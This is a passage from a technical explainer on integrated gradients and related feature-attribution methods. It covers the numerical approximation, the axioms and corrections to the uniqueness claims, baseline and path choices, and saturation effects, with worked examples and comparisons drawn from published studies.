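Exact ties like this should be rare, but near a tie, a small change in the input can move all the credit for the maximum from one input to the other. It all goes to x₁ at (1, 0.99) and to x₂ at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that IG can change abruptly with the input when the model has kinks, but that its rate of change is limited when the rate of change of the model's gradient is limited.

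### The calculation step by step

A computer replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Pick a baseline x′ and a number of steps m, and create m inputs along the line from x′ to x.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen output at each of them.
3. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
4. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Add up the attributions and compare the total with f(x) − f(x′).

Approximating the integral with m steps takes m gradient computations instead of one, though they can run as a batch. For text, the method interpolates between embeddings, the vectors that represent the words, because words themselves have no intermediate values. A word's attribution is then the sum of the attributions to the entries of its vector.

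For the running example, f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the exact attribution is 0.993. The formula published by Sundararajan and colleagues samples the slope at the right-hand end of each step. With 10 steps, it averages the slopes at 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1, which fall from 3.03 to 0.03, and gives 0.766. This is much closer than the 0.034 from gradient × input, which is the same sum with a single step. It is still 23% too low because the curve is steepest between 0 and 0.1, and the first sample is at the end of that stretch.

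| Sampling points | Steps | Estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end of each step | 10 | 0.766 | 0.228 |
| Right-hand end of each step | 50 | 0.944 | 0.049 |
| Right-hand end of each step | 250 | 0.983 | 0.010 |
| Middle of each step | 10 | 0.983 | 0.010 |

The midpoint rule, which samples the gradient in the middle of each step, is as accurate with 10 gradients as the right-hand rule is with about 250, and it takes no more computation per step. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of the right-hand rule and quarters the error of the midpoint rule. The midpoint rule's advantage is smaller in a ReLU network, where the slope jumps instead of changing smoothly. A jump can fall anywhere within a step, so in the worst case doubling the number of steps only halves the midpoint rule's error.

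IG also handles the shared ceiling, where both the gradient and single-input removal fail. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), the path from (0, 0) passes through (α, α). Both slopes are 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 after that, so each averages 0.5. Each input gets an attribution of 0.5, and the two add up to the function's full rise from 0 to 1.

### Using the completeness gap to choose the number of steps

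The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the computed attributions and f(x) − f(x′). The exact attributions have no gap, so any gap comes from the approximation or from a bug. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), but they used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They advise developers to check the gap and add steps if it is too large. The running example needs 50 right-hand steps to get within 5%.

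Some models need many samples because their output can rise sharply over a small part of the path. Suppose the output climbs steadily from 0 to 1 within one hundredth of the path and is flat elsewhere. With 50 evenly spaced samples, at most one lands on the climb, where the slope is 100. The estimate is therefore either 0 or 2, while the correct value is 1. In both cases, the error is visible as a gap between the estimate and the actual change in output.

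In practice, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output can be very small. In the 2016 language-model example where "than" followed "more", the four words in the table published by Sundararajan and colleagues scored −0.181, −0.136, 0.189 and 0.661. These scores add up to 0.532, and the predicted probability was 0.531. This comparison assumes that the output at the baseline was close to zero, as it was for nearly all their sentences. The score for "more" is larger than the predicted probability because two of the other words have negative scores.

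If the gap stays the same when you double the number of steps, more steps probably won't help. The likely causes are a mismatch between the two calculations, such as taking gradients of the logit but measuring the difference in probabilities, or randomness that was left on.

The gap can be small even when the attributions are wrong, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, exp(−5x₂) − exp(−5x₁) applies the running example to x₁ and subtracts the same curve in x₂. The output is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Ten right-hand steps give attributions of 0.766 and −0.766, which add up to exactly 0, although each is off by 0.228. It is worth doubling the number of steps once to check that the individual attributions barely change. When the output difference is close to zero, it makes more sense to compare the gap with the sum of the attributions' absolute values than with that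 difference.

Even when every integral is accurate, a small gap does not show whether the credit went to the right features. Assigning the entire output difference to the first feature and zero to all the others would leave no gap. A small gap also does not test the baseline, because the attributions sum to the output difference for any baseline.

### The 2016 deletion test

The deletion test on Inception in the previous section, where IG's ranking beat the gradient's, was an early attempt to check how IG divides credit among pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the top-ranked pixels, 100 per round for 50 rounds. After each round, they averaged the drop in the winning class's score over all the rounds so far.

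The comparison favours IG because the test replaced pixels with black, which was also IG's baseline. IG multiplies each averaged slope by the pixel's distance from black, so a pixel that is already black gets zero. The plain gradient has no such factor and can rank a black pixel near the top, even though blacking it out changes nothing. This benefit to IG has little to do with averaging. Gradient × input includes the same multiplication, so it would have been a fairer comparison. Without it, the test can't show how much of IG's advantage came from sampling the whole path.

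The same paper also reports that integrated gradients exposed an architectural fault in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Several carbon atoms had the same attribution, 0.0043, even though they were bonded to different neighbours. The network had only one convolution layer, so it never fully combined an atom's features with those of its neighbours. Anyone could confirm this fault by reading the design, but a plain gradient might well have exposed it too, because atoms that the network treats identically also have identical gradients.

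Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a bad attribution from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image, so they turned to axioms.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that any attribution method should have certain properties. Besides completeness, they are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
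- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently they are built.
- Dummy: a feature on which the function doesn't depend gets zero. (The 2017 paper treats this as a second part of sensitivity.)
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

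Integrated gradients has all of these properties. The gradient fails sensitivity because, on the clipped ramp, it is zero at an input where the output differs from the output at the baseline.

A path method replaces the straight line with another curve from the baseline to the input. For x₁·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the straight line gives each input 1/2. Lerma and Lucas show that a curve gives x₁ the area beneath it in the unit square and x₂ the area above it. The curve x₂ = x₁² therefore gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, which also add up to 1.

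The two uniqueness claims in the 2017 paper are false as stated: that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

### What was wrong with the uniqueness claims

The claim about path methods relied on Eric Friedman's 2004 cost-sharing theorem. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem's assumptions don't fit neural networks. In cost sharing, extra demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Removing the restriction against negative values also allows paths that double back on themselves, which Friedman's theorem excludes.

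Take x₁·x₂ again, and suppose the path goes once anticlockwise around the unit square, then along the bottom edge and up the right-hand side to (1, 1). This path attributes −1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. Completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance all hold, yet x₁ gets a negative score even though the function never falls as x₁ rises. No path that keeps moving towards the input could give x₁ a negative score here, and neither could any average of such paths.

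Lundstrom and colleagues correct the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual values. For smooth models, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom exactly when it averages attributions over paths on which no feature reverses direction. They extend the result to ReLU networks, provided that the paths don't run along kinks.

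That family has many members besides IG, including the Shapley–Shubik method, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value along the entire path, whereas Shapley–Shubik splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these results is somewhat subjective. Their practical objection to Shapley–Shubik is the amount of computation, since each order takes 10,000 evaluations for an image of 100 × 100 pixels and there are 10,000! orders to average over.

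The claim that symmetry singles out IG fails because the axiom only restricts features that have equal baseline values and equal input values. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others, so it satisfies the axiom without being IG. They admit that the example is artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved several characterisations that do single out IG, but each one needs an extra axiom that a user could reasonably reject.

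| Assumptions | What the distinctive axiom requires |
|---|---|
| A single path that never doubles back, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Converting an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves the attributions unchanged |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the baseline is zero, credit is proportional to each input's value |
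| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity | If one feature's slope never exceeds another's, its attribution per unit of change doesn't either, even across two models |
| A rule for products of powers, and continuity of Taylor approximations (smooth models only) | Credit for a product of powers is proportional to the exponents |

With a baseline of (0, 0), IG divides the output of x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ in proportion to the exponents, crediting x₁ with 100/101 and x₂ with 1/101. Shapley–Shubik gives half to each, because setting either to zero makes the product zero. Someone who wants to know what the output depends on might prefer the equal split. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find IG's answer more equitable, but they doubt that any single attribution method is best and concede that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models.

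None of this makes IG less accurate. It removes the argument that anyone who accepts a few mild axioms is committed to IG.

### DeepLIFT and what it gives up

DeepLIFT handles saturation without sampling a path. It runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline, then works backwards through the layers using finite differences instead of slopes. Its simplest version, the Rescale rule, sets each unit's multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

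For the clipped ramp 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The multiplier is 0.5, whereas the slope at x = 2 is 0. Multiplying through the network gives x the correct contribution of 1. This takes one backward pass instead of dozens, but the software needs access to the network's internals and special rules for each type of unit.

In exchange, DeepLIFT loses implementation invariance. Derivatives obey the chain rule, so it doesn't matter how a network breaks a function into stages. Finite differences don't obey it in general once a stage has several inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two networks:

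- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The functions f and g give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g. In f, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1, and the half of that rise below zero has no effect on the output, so the multiplier is 0.5. In g, it rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both functions.

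The answer for g makes some sense, since setting x₂ to zero would raise the output by 1. But the explanation depends on how the function is written, and training can produce either version for reasons as trivial as the random starting weights. How much this matters in practice depends on how far the multipliers differ from average slopes. Sarpong and Commey note that the Rescale rule converges to IG as the steps between inputs become small.

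### When gradient × input is nearly enough

Some models don't need this extra work. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that every attribution method satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity equals gradient × input plus a remainder that comes from curvature. The result holds for any baseline if the input value is replaced by its change from the baseline.

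To prove this, we write a smooth f as its tangent plane at a chosen point plus a remainder R. By linearity, the attribution of f is the attribution of the plane plus the attribution of R. The plane is a constant plus one term wᵢxᵢ for each feature, where wᵢ is the slope of f along feature i at the chosen point. By dummy, no other feature gets credit for wᵢxᵢ, so by completeness feature i gets exactly wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). All methods that satisfy linearity, dummy and completeness therefore give the same attributions for the plane and can differ only on R.

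The theorem holds in the running example, but the tangent at x = 1 contributes only 0.034 and the remainder contributes 0.960.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also bound the remainder by the largest curvature of f, but the bound doesn't apply to IG, because it assumes that a small change in the model's outputs causes at most a proportionately small change in the attributions. For example, adding ε·sin(n(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes its output by at most ε, but it changes the IG attributions between (0, 0) and (1, 1) by εn and −εn, which grow in size without limit as n increases.

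A usable bound follows from the IG formula itself. If M is the largest curvature along the path (strictly, the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives), the gradient can't change by more than M times the distance travelled. Averaging over the path gives

|IGᵢ − (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ(x)| ≤ ½·M·|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|·‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the length of the path. For the running example with a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, M is 0.28 and the two methods can differ by at most 0.0014. They give 0.0044 and 0.0034. With a baseline of 0, M is 25 and the bound is 12.5, which is no help at all.

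So gradient × change is a reasonable approximation to IG when the path is short or the model is nearly linear along it. In a ReLU network, the two agree exactly if no unit switches on or off between the baseline and the input. But a path from a black image to a photograph normally crosses many kinks, where units switch and the curvature is infinite. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending their result to ReLU networks by smoothing them slightly, but M grows as the smoothing is reduced, and the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful.

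They see their theorem as an argument against the axioms, because methods that satisfy the axioms may inherit the faults of gradient × input, including its tendency to act as an edge detector. They keep only linearity and build a different framework on it. The worry seems justified for nearly linear models, but when the model is strongly curved along the path, the remainder is large enough for IG to behave quite differently from gradient × input.

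### One input and one path

IG only uses information about the model on the line between the baseline and the input. For example, suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ + 5(x₁ − x₂)². On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the squared term and its slopes are zero, so IG gives each input 1. But setting x₂ to zero at (1, 1) raises the output from 2 to 6, even though its positive attribution suggests that removing it would lower the output.

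The scores also can't show how features work together, a limitation that Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2016. At (1, 1), x₁·x₂ and min(1, x₁ + x₂) both output 1, and IG gives each input 0.5 in each function. But removing one input reduces the product to 0 and leaves the capped sum at 1.

Each attribution also applies to only one input value. In the running example, the contribution at x = 1 is 0.993. Scaling that proportionally to x = 0.2 gives 0.199, but the true contribution there is 0.632. A different input needs its own path and its own set of gradients.

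## Choosing the baseline and the path

Integrated gradients averages slopes between the baseline and the input, so the baseline determines which part of each input's range is included in the average. In the running example, 1 − exp(−5x), an input of x = 1 has an attribution of 0.993 with a baseline of 0 but only 0.075 with a baseline of 0.5, because most of the curve's rise is below x = 0.5. Both numbers are correct, since the first is the rise in output from x = 0 to x = 1 and the second is the rise from x = 0.5 to x = 1.

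With more than one input, the baseline also affects how much credit each input gets. For the function x₁·x₂, the slope for each input equals the value of the other. At (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input 0.5, as in the previous section. With a baseline of (0, 1), x₂ stays at 1, so the slope for x₁ is 1 along the whole path, and x₁ gets 1 while x₂ gets 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 in both cases.

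### Why a feature at its baseline value gets zero

IG gives zero attribution to any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline, because it multiplies the feature's average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With an all-zeros baseline, a blood sugar level of 0 gets zero attribution for the model's prediction of high risk, even though that level would be fatal.

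Black pixels have the same problem when the baseline is a black image. In one photograph that Sturmfels and colleagues tested, the IG map did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) shows a Doberman whose black coat receives no attribution, while the white background does.

A feature that gets zero here can still be important. In the product example with a baseline of (0, 1), x₂ gets zero because it didn't change, so it can't explain the difference between the two outputs. Yet lowering x₂ to 0 would take the output to 0. Sturmfels and colleagues accept this as part of what a baseline means, since a missing feature shouldn't get credit. This causes trouble when the baseline is a black image, because the object itself can be black.

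Gradient × input always assigns zero attribution to a feature whose value is zero, because its baseline is fixed at zero. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) call such methods "implicit-baseline" attribution in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. The meaning of zero depends on the preprocessing. If the pipeline subtracts each feature's mean, an input of zeros is the average input, so the same code can compare a photograph with black in one project and with the average colour in another.

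### What speaks for each choice

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline at which the model's output is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the whole output. A black image gave a near-zero output for their image models, and they suggested a vector of zeros for text. However, an input of zeros may be nothing like the data.

The mean of the data is a suitable baseline for asking what is unusual about an input. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, recommend it to scientists who want to see which departures from the average state affected a prediction. But the mean can be an impossible input. If 30% of a bank's customers own a home, and home ownership is coded as 0 or 1, the mean is 0.3, a value no customer can have.

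Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternative baselines for images. One sets each pixel to the end of the valid range furthest from its original value, so no pixel matches its baseline value. But the resulting image contains a lot of information about the original, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy looks more like missing information, but blurring hardly changes smooth areas, so pixels that resemble their neighbours may get little attribution. Random noise avoids this bias, though a few pixels will match the noise by chance and get little or no attribution unless you average over several draws.

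A contrasting example is the natural choice of baseline when the question is why the model predicted one thing rather than another. To see why a network read a digit as 5 rather than 6, you can use a 6 as the baseline. This works less well for photographs, because a random picture of another class differs from the input almost everywhere, mostly in ways unrelated to the class. Zhuo and Ge therefore construct the baseline. Their method, IG², changes the input step by step until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of the contrasting picture. The pixels that change most are those the network uses to tell the two apart.

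### Expected gradients

Another option is to use many baselines. Expected gradients, a method by Gabriel Erion and colleagues, draws them from the training data and averages the attributions:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))],

where x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. In practice, each sample uses a new baseline and one random point on the path from it, so 500 samples take 500 gradients. The attributions add up to the output at x minus the average output over the baselines, apart from sampling error. They therefore explain why this prediction differs from a typical one.

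Suppose half the training examples for x₁·x₂ are (0, 0) and half are (0, 1). At (1, 1), expected gradients averages the two attributions from the start of this section, giving 0.75 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂. In the running example, with training values spread evenly from 0 to 1, x = 1 gets 0.192, which is its output minus the average output of 0.801.

Because expected gradients uses varied baselines, no single colour automatically gets zero attribution, but positive and negative differences between the input and the baselines can still cancel. In a linear model, the attribution reduces to wᵢ·(xᵢ − the mean of feature i), so a feature at its average value gets zero, just as it would with the mean as the baseline. Expected gradients also needs more samples than IG to converge, because it averages over baselines as well as positions on the path.

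### One temperature network, four maps

Mamalakis and colleagues show how much the baseline can matter. They trained a small network on climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. Its input is a map of one year's surface air temperature, with 10,512 grid cells. Its output is that year's global mean temperature averaged over 80 simulations. The averaging largely removes natural swings such as El Niño and leaves the effect of outside influences such as greenhouse gases. The network's average error on simulations not used in training was about 0.07°C.

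For one simulated map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C. They explained this prediction against four baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Difference to explain | Where most of the credit went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
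| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The Himalayas are very important for explaining why 2022 was warmer than the 19th century, but not why it was warmer than 0°C. The opposite holds for many parts of the deep tropics. All four maps are defensible, but a scientist studying global warming would probably want the one that compares 2022 with 1850–1880. That map assigns almost no importance to the high latitudes, even though they warmed strongly. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a reliable guide to global warming.

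The comparison with 0°C is the least informative, because no training map resembled that baseline and zero depends on the temperature scale. In kelvin, a baseline of zero would be a planet at −273°C.

They repeated the analysis with Deep SHAP, a different attribution method that also lets the user set the baseline, and got almost identical maps whenever the baseline was the same. They attributed this to the simple network and the nearly linear task. If so, maps made with different baselines differ mainly because the temperature differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ differ, and averaging the slopes matters little. Someone comparing the two methods with different baselines could therefore mistake the effect of the baseline for a disagreement between methods.

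Mamalakis and colleagues think that classifiers need only one baseline, provided it carries no information, because the classes already provide the comparison. This seems too optimistic. Choosing a class settles which output to explain, but a black pixel still gets zero attribution with a black baseline and usually a nonzero attribution with a white one.

### Image tests have not found a best baseline

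Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that the Inception V4 network had classified correctly, but did not name a best one. They replaced the top-ranked pixels with average or blurred values and measured how quickly the logit fell. Rankings based on training images or uniform noise did better than most of the others, and the blurred baseline did equally well when the test also used blurring. When they instead removed a box around each attribution map's centre of mass, all the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than random maps.

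A newer comparison suggests that the best baseline depends on the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 network. It reports DiffID, which combines the deletion test with an insertion test that adds the top-ranked pixels back and measures how quickly the score recovers. A higher DiffID is better.

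| Method | Zero | Mean | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG (straight line) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each method has a different best baseline. Zero, the usual default, is the worst of the three baselines for IG and the best for spectral IG, the method the paper proposes.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines and finds that their effects on stability depend on the network. A baseline's rank also depends on the score used. On EVA-02, a vision transformer, the window-permutation baseline ranked first of the twelve on one score and last on two others.

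The tests also favour some baselines. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, IG and gradient × input are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the tester replaces pixels with zeros. When the tester uses uniform noise instead, other methods are best. You therefore can't use a deletion test to choose a baseline, because the test's replacement value is already a choice of baseline.

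### The same endpoints, another path

As with x₁·x₂ in the previous section, the path can change the attributions even when the baseline and the input are fixed. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.8), with a baseline of (0, 0), the straight-line path attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because x₂ is smaller all along that path.

Now suppose the path raises x₂ to 0.8 first and then raises x₁ to 1. The output climbs to 0.8 as x₂ rises, stays there until x₁ passes 0.8, and then climbs to 1. This path attributes 0.8 to x₂, which is the output x₂ produces alone, and 0.2 to x₁, which is what x₁ adds to it.

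The choice of path affects the attributions only when inputs interact. If each term in the model depends on only one input, every path gives the same attributions. As Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) note in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, moving faster or slower along a path leaves the exact integral unchanged and affects only the error from using a limited number of steps.

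### Intermediate inputs that resemble no real data

The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, which a camera could have taken, but the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure. Training does little to control a model's slopes on blended images like this, yet IG gives them the same weight as slopes at realistic inputs. Sturmfels and colleagues observe that critics of deletion tests object to unrealistic inputs for the same reason. Expected gradients also has this problem, because only the ends of its paths are real data.

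For the genetic models that Niwarthana and colleagues study, a straight line between inputs isn't possible. At each position in the genome, a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant, and the model looks up a learned vector for that number. It has no vector for 1.5 copies, so it has no output or gradient there. A straight line between the vectors is possible, but it passes through combinations that nobody in the data carries.

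They solve this by routing the path through real people's genotypes. They link each person in the training data to those with the most similar genotypes, then find the shortest route from a healthy person to the patient. Straight segments connect each person's vector to the next along the route. Completeness still holds, because the change in output over the whole route is the sum of the changes over its segments.

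On a winding route, though, a variant that is the same in the baseline and the patient could change along the way and receive credit before changing back. To prevent this, the method only passes through people who match the baseline and the patient at every variant where those two agree. If no such route exists, it uses a straight line.

On a model that predicts Parkinson's disease, these routes gave more faithful rankings than IG in both of the paper's removal tests. However, the method does not satisfy symmetry, and it also fails implementation invariance because its attributions depend on the learned vectors. The points between one person and the next are still unobserved, although each gap is usually shorter than the direct line from the baseline to the input.

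For images, some methods use a generative model to produce more natural intermediate pictures. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) takes this approach but warns that a realistic-looking picture doesn't necessarily lie where the data are.

Even when a path stays within the data, the data don't determine how much of the change in output to attribute to each input. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁² in the data, and compare the models x₁ and x₁ + 5(x₂ − x₁²). They give the same output for every input in the data, and both outputs rise by 1 along the curve x₂ = x₁² from (0, 0) to (1, 1). But the attributions to x₁ and x₂ along this curve are 1 and 0 for the first model, and −4 and 5 for the second.

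### FRInGe follows the model's predictions

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a baseline prediction, one that gives every class the same probability, instead of a preselected baseline image. It finds the shortest route from the actual prediction to the uniform one under a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, so the geometry comes from the model's predictions rather than the data. Starting from the input image, it then changes the pixels in small steps so that the network's predictions roughly follow this route. The final image is the baseline, and the attributions come from the gradients, along the way, of the logit for the class being explained.

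The paper compares FRInGe with ten existing methods on six ImageNet networks. FRInGe did best on a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in the model's confidence. On that test, it beat all ten methods on five of the six networks. With ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for IG. The next-best method in the paper's main table, BlurIG, scored 0.577, a difference within the margin of error.

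On the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, BlurIG scored better than the other existing methods and FRInGe on both networks in that table. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that the tests may have favored BlurIG because they removed pixels by blurring, and BlurIG's path also gradually blurs the image.

Part of FRInGe's advantage comes from a preference for smooth changes to the image, and it scored lower on the insertion tests without it. The steps can stop before the prediction becomes uniform, in which case the attributions add up to the difference in the model's output between the input and the image actually reached. Even a uniform prediction wouldn't guarantee that the final image contains no trace of the object. I think FRInGe is a promising way to avoid picking a baseline colour, but you still need to inspect the baseline.

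### Causal Integrated Gradients moves credit upstream

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) deals with inputs that cause one another. Suppose a model's output is x₂, and each unit increase in x₁ raises x₂ by 0.8 in the real world. For the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), IG attributes the whole change in output to x₂ because the model never uses x₁. Causal Integrated Gradients (CIG) assigns 0.8 to x₁ for its effect through x₂, and 0.2 to x₂ for the part that x₁ doesn't explain.

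The user supplies a graph showing which inputs cause which. CIG trains a second model to predict each input from its direct causes, then uses that model's slopes to pass credit from the input back to those causes. The calculation still evaluates the original model on the straight line from the baseline to the input, although Michiels and colleagues describe the method as routing the path along the causal graph. CIG therefore changes which inputs get credit but doesn't make the intermediate inputs more realistic.

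On synthetic data with known causes, CIG ranked the inputs at the top of the causal graph almost exactly by their true effects, while IG did much worse. In simulated gene data, CIG was also the best at finding the regulator genes that drove the simulation. Both tests were favourable to CIG because it was given the correct causal graph.

The most realistic test used real immune cells, some exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers an antiviral response. No complete causal graph exists for these cells, so CIG used one built from a database of known interactions. CIG ranked the regulators that respond to interferon-β higher than IG or Deep SHAP did, while those two methods gave higher ranks to the genes whose activity differed most between exposed and unexposed cells. These results fit CIG's purpose, since a regulator can drive a large response without changing much itself.

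Removing or reversing links in the graph made CIG worse, while adding false links did little harm. CIG also breaks the dummy axiom, because an input that doesn't affect the model's output can get credit. Michiels and colleagues describe it as "true to the data rather than to the model" and say it isn't meant for debugging. A biologist deciding which gene to test next could reasonably start with CIG's ranking, but it could mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the network uses.

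## When flat stretches of the path dominate the result

Integrated gradients (IG) averages slopes over the whole path, including any part where the output has already levelled off. The output's slope along the path is a sum with one term per feature, and large terms can cancel and leave the output flat. IG computes each feature's attribution from its own term, so the flat part can still contribute substantially to individual attributions.

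Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that both go from 0 to 1. Over the first 28% of the path, the output rises by 0.9 and the two inputs have equal slopes. Over the remaining 72%, the output rises by only 0.1. The inputs share that rise equally too, but x₁'s slope includes an extra +2 and x₂'s an extra −2. Over 72% of the path, these extra slopes add 1.44 to x₁'s attribution and subtract 1.44 from x₂'s.

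| Part of the path | Rise in output | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 28% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Remaining 72% | 0.1 | 1.49 | −1.39 |
| Whole path | 1.0 | 1.94 | −0.94 |

The stretch that produced a tenth of the rise determines which input ranks first and makes the score for x₂ negative. The completeness gap doesn't reveal this, because the attributions still add up to 1.

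Images have many more terms that can cancel. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 terms. If they all had the same size and random signs, their absolute values would add up to about 388 times the typical size of their sum.

### How much the flat part contributes

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on three ImageNet classifiers in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They split each path where the logit first reached 90% of its total rise, then computed attributions for each part separately. They used 2,500 images, 200 steps per path and an all-zeros baseline, which is grey after preprocessing. The size of an attribution map here is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values.

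| Network | Point where 90% of the rise is complete | Size of later part ÷ size of earlier part |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 |

On Inception-v3, the part of the path that added the last 10% of the logit's rise had about two and a half times as much attribution as the part that added the first 90%. When the cut was moved to 99% of the rise, the later part's attribution still had 1.6 times the norm of the earlier part's. The early flattening also shows that the 2016 result for Inception was not limited to black baselines, since these images faded in from grey.

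Much of the ratio comes from the difference in length between the two parts of the path. On Inception-v3, the earlier part covers 0.28 of the path and the later part 0.72, so the later part is about 2.6 times as long. The averaged gradient is therefore about as large on the flat stretch as on the rise, and the output stays level mainly because the terms cancel.

Miglani and colleagues also compared the maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. Full IG had a similarity of 0.88 with the later part and 0.63 with the earlier part. These values mostly follow from the sizes of the two parts, because a sum resembles its larger component, though the paper counts them as additional evidence that saturated gradients dominate. Two maps with a size ratio of 2.5 and a similarity of 0.26, the value the paper reports between the two parts, would have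 similarities of 0.94 and 0.56 with their sum. The 0.26 is more informative, since it means the two parts highlight largely different pixels.

They tested which part ranks pixels better by replacing pixels with zeros, once starting from the highest-ranked and once from the lowest-ranked, and measuring the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking, and an area of zero means the order made no difference.

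| Network | Full IG | Earlier part only | Later part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.249 | 0.284 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.081 |

Dropping the later part improved the score by 11% to 17%. The later part scored worst on its own, but still well above zero, so its gradients carried some information about which pixels mattered. Dropping it also made the maps slightly steadier. On Inception-v3, the largest change caused by any of ten small random perturbations was 53% of the map's norm for the earlier part and 57% for full IG.

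### Cutting or reweighting the path

Split IG, the simplest remedy, keeps the earlier part of the path and discards the rest. You can find the cut from the outputs that an ordinary IG run already produces, so Split IG needs no extra gradients. With a 90% threshold, the attributions add up to 90% of the output difference, apart from numerical error, so the loss of completeness is known.

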